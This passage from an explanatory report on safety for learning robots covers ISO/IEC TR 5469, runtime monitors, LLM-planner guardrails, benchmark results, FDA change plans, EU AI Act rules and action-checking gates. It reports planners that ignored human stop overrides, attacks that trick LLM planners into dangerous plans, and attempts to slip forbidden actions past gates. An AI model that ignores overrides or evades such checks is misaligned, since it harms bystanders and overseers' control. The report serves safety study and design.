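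With this solution, the robot still slows for plastic wrap. A maker that wants the detector to override the scanner should freeze the detector.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that the two standards organisations published in 2024, distinguishes uses of AI by how close they are to a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
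|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The detector triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for early signs of brake faults |
| B1, B2 | Engineers use it only while developing a safety system | A program suggests the scanner's zone |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The planner decides how often the scanner has to intervene |
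| D | Outside the safety function, and separation keeps it from having any effect | A model predicts tomorrow's orders |

Unless the maker limits a learned planner's behaviour as well as separating its software, the planner belongs at level C, though it is easily mistaken for level D. Suppose it learns to drive close to people, so the protective stop has to act 50 times a day instead of five. If the stop function breaks, the robot has ten times as many chances to hit someone before a self-test finds the fault.

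The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No known set of methods is enough for Class III. A frozen detector that triggers the stop could be in Class II if the maker can point to suitable methods, such as those used in a safety case. A detector that keeps learning in the same role probably belongs in Class III, because there is no agreed way to test versions that do not exist yet.

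A technical report contains guidance but no requirements, so a maker cannot claim conformity with it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A maker should check which parts are available. Following the specification would not by itself give a presumption of conformity under EU machinery law.

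### What tests of monitors have found

*SOTER* (Ankush Desai and colleagues, 2019) describes a framework for building Simplex-style monitors. They tested it on a simulated drone that flew between random points for 104 hours. The backup controllers took over 109 times, avoiding possible failures. The advanced controllers were in control more than 96% of the time, so the monitor reduced performance only slightly. But the drone crashed 34 times, each time because the computer ran the monitor or the backup too late. Even a correct monitor therefore needs a computer that is guaranteed to run each program on time.

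In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026), Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues tested a guardrail for robots that plan their actions with a large language model. Attackers can trick such a model into planning something dangerous, such as blocking an exit. The guardrail uses a second language model, which does not receive the attacker's messages, to turn general safety rules into exact ones for the robot's surroundings. A conventional program then checks the plan against these rules and corrects it if necessary. In simulation and on a real robot, the guardrail reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out under attack from 92% to less than 2.5%, without making the robots worse at safe tasks.

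That is a large improvement, but 2.5% is still one unsafe plan in 40. The guardrail also depends on a learned model and on the robot's map, so it has the same weakness as a monitor that relies on a learned sensor. It would be useful alongside the example robot's scanner, but it would be a poor replacement for it.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) measured the drawbacks of such controls with a benchmark of 125 scenarios in simulated homes, 25 for each of five problems. One planner only tried to finish its task. Another was the same planner with a filter that checked permissions, software versions and changes in conditions, and recorded its decisions.

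| Problem | Measure | Plain planner | With filter | Tasks completed, plain | Tasks completed, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Share of actions that were unauthorised | 34% | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Worsening conditions | Changes noticed | 56% | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Faults during the task | Faults contained locally | 100% | 100% | 48% | 44% |
| Software upgrade during the task | Upgrades noticed | 40% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
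| Human override | Overrides obeyed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Overall, the filter reduced task completion from 89.6% to 69.6%. Almost half of this loss came from the override scenarios. Some of these overrides were orders to stop, and a robot that obeys one will often leave its task unfinished, so the filter's true harm to performance is probably smaller than 20 percentage points.

Two other planners, which imitate published designs, completed about as many tasks as the plain one. One, which chooses actions by estimating whether they are feasible, detected 68% of upgrades but obeyed no overrides. The other, which writes its own control code, detected 40% of upgrades and obeyed 40% of overrides. A buyer who compared only completed tasks would therefore prefer the three planners that often or always ignored people.

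The filtered planner was much weaker at adapting its plan to the new permissions than at noticing an upgrade. It scored 0.32 out of 1 for adapting, and the others scored zero. A robot that detects a new version and then refuses to continue is safe in many situations, but someone still has to sort out the problem in the warehouse.

These results are limited evidence. The filter contains a check for most of the problems in the benchmark, so its high scores are unsurprising. Qin and colleagues also wrote the permission tables that define a correct answer. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in real use. Even a result of 25 overrides obeyed out of 25 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence. None of the scenarios tests a robot that changes its own parameters.

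### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices with AI submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application. Congress wrote this option into law in 2022. The agency's guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change precisely enough to test it. It also states whether the maker or the software itself will make the change, and whether every device will receive the same one.
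- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed pass marks and deliver the update.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes affect one another, and how the protocol controls those risks.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in 2020 with a plan for later changes.

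For the example robot's detector, a plan might allow up to six retrained versions a year to better recognize people in unusual postures or clothing. The sensors, intended purpose and maximum reaction time of 0.2 s could not change. Each version would have to detect the person in all of 3,000 unseen encounters and be no worse than its predecessor for any posture. The maker would release each version in stages and halt the release after the first late stop.

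Such a plan removes the legal side of the first conflict, because the approval covers a range of versions instead of one. It does not supply the missing evidence if the robot changes itself every night. A fleet that learns this way is expected to produce roughly 180 harmful changes a year, and an automatic test that catches 95% of them would still miss about nine. The plan also does not make versions easier to identify or reverse unless its protocol includes a way to do so. Performance suffers when a useful change falls outside the plan's description and has to wait for a new approval.

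Article 43(4) of the AI Act contains a similar exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. According to the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider must determine the changes to the system "and its performance" at the initial conformity assessment. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical solutions that keep the system compliant.

On a strict reading, the exception could almost never apply, because nobody knows in advance which parameters a system will learn. The provider can, however, set performance limits in advance, such as the highest acceptable miss rate for each posture, and describe the tests that enforce them. Reading the exception to cover learning within those limits gives it a purpose, but no court has confirmed this reading. Unlike the FDA, the Act does not require an authority to approve the plan separately. A notified body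 will review the plan only if the product law requires one to be involved.

The exception will cover high-risk AI in surgical robots but not the example robot, because machinery law is not required to reflect the exception. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, machinery law must reflect the whole of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains the rules on technical documentation. Makers of machinery may therefore have to describe planned changes in detail without getting the exception that goes with the description.

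The detailed description would still help makers prove that they had planned a change, and a planned change doesn't count as a substantial modification under machinery law. They could include the monitor's fixed limits and the bounds on the machine's settings in the same plan.

Machine makers will also be able to test such plans in regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled programmes in which an authority lets companies develop and test AI systems under agreed conditions. The AI Act's provisions on sandboxes will extend to machinery once machinery law contains the AI requirements.

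### A traceable identity for each robot

A plan or a monitor limits what a robot may do, but an inspector still needs to know which limits applied to which robot on a given day. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes giving each learning robot an identity that does not depend on its changing parameters.

The maker or operator writes a document stating what the robot is for, what it may not do, which skills and body it may use, who may update it and how it keeps its records. A hash of this document becomes the robot's public identity. A software gate checks the effect of each proposed action against the document. If the robot learns something within these limits, it records the change in a signed log and its identity stays the same. If it needs wider limits, the operator has to sign a new version, which changes the hash.

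Suppose robot 217's document excludes the loading bay. The planner can learn new routes without changing the hash, but if it proposes a shortcut through the loading bay, the gate blocks it. If the operator later signs a permission for night deliveries, the log records when the limits changed and who approved the change. After an accident, an inspector can establish which limits were in force, but can't tell from the hash how the robot would have behaved within them, so the hash solves only part of the identification problem.

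The evidence comes from software tests without a physical robot. Qin and colleagues ran 32 attempts to get a forbidden action past several kinds of gate. A gate that checked only the names of actions let 75% through. Two gates that examined the text of commands or the files they named let 50% and 25% through. A gate that traced what each action did stopped all 32. However, the researchers built this last gate after some of the attacks had defeated the simpler ones, which gave it an advantage it would not have against new attacks.

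They also tested whether simpler methods could replace the gate. When they taught three small language models a specific rule, the models became more cautious in general but did not reliably apply the rule. They then asked two advanced models from different companies the same 24 questions to see whether behaviour could reveal if one model had replaced the other. The two models gave identical answers. A maker who relies on a supplier's model should therefore not expect a short behavioural test to show that the supplier has replaced it.

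The gate's guarantee depends on a component that correctly determines the effect of every action. No program can do this for all possible software, so the robot must be limited to actions whose effects the gate can trace. Tracing effects is harder for a robot than for the software in the tests. Driving forward 2 m is harmless or dangerous depending on who is standing there, and the gate has to get that information from a sensor, so it has the same weakness as the runtime monitor.

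Requests for wider limits could also overwhelm the operator who signs them. If each of the 500 robots makes one request a month, the operator has to decide on about 24 every working day and may soon approve them by habit. Qin and colleagues suggest a lighter procedure for routine extensions within a range the operator has already approved.

They built a system that implements these steps, and they disclose their interest in it. They know of no demonstration that follows a single robot through its whole working life, with and without these controls, to test whether the protection justifies the burden of the controls.
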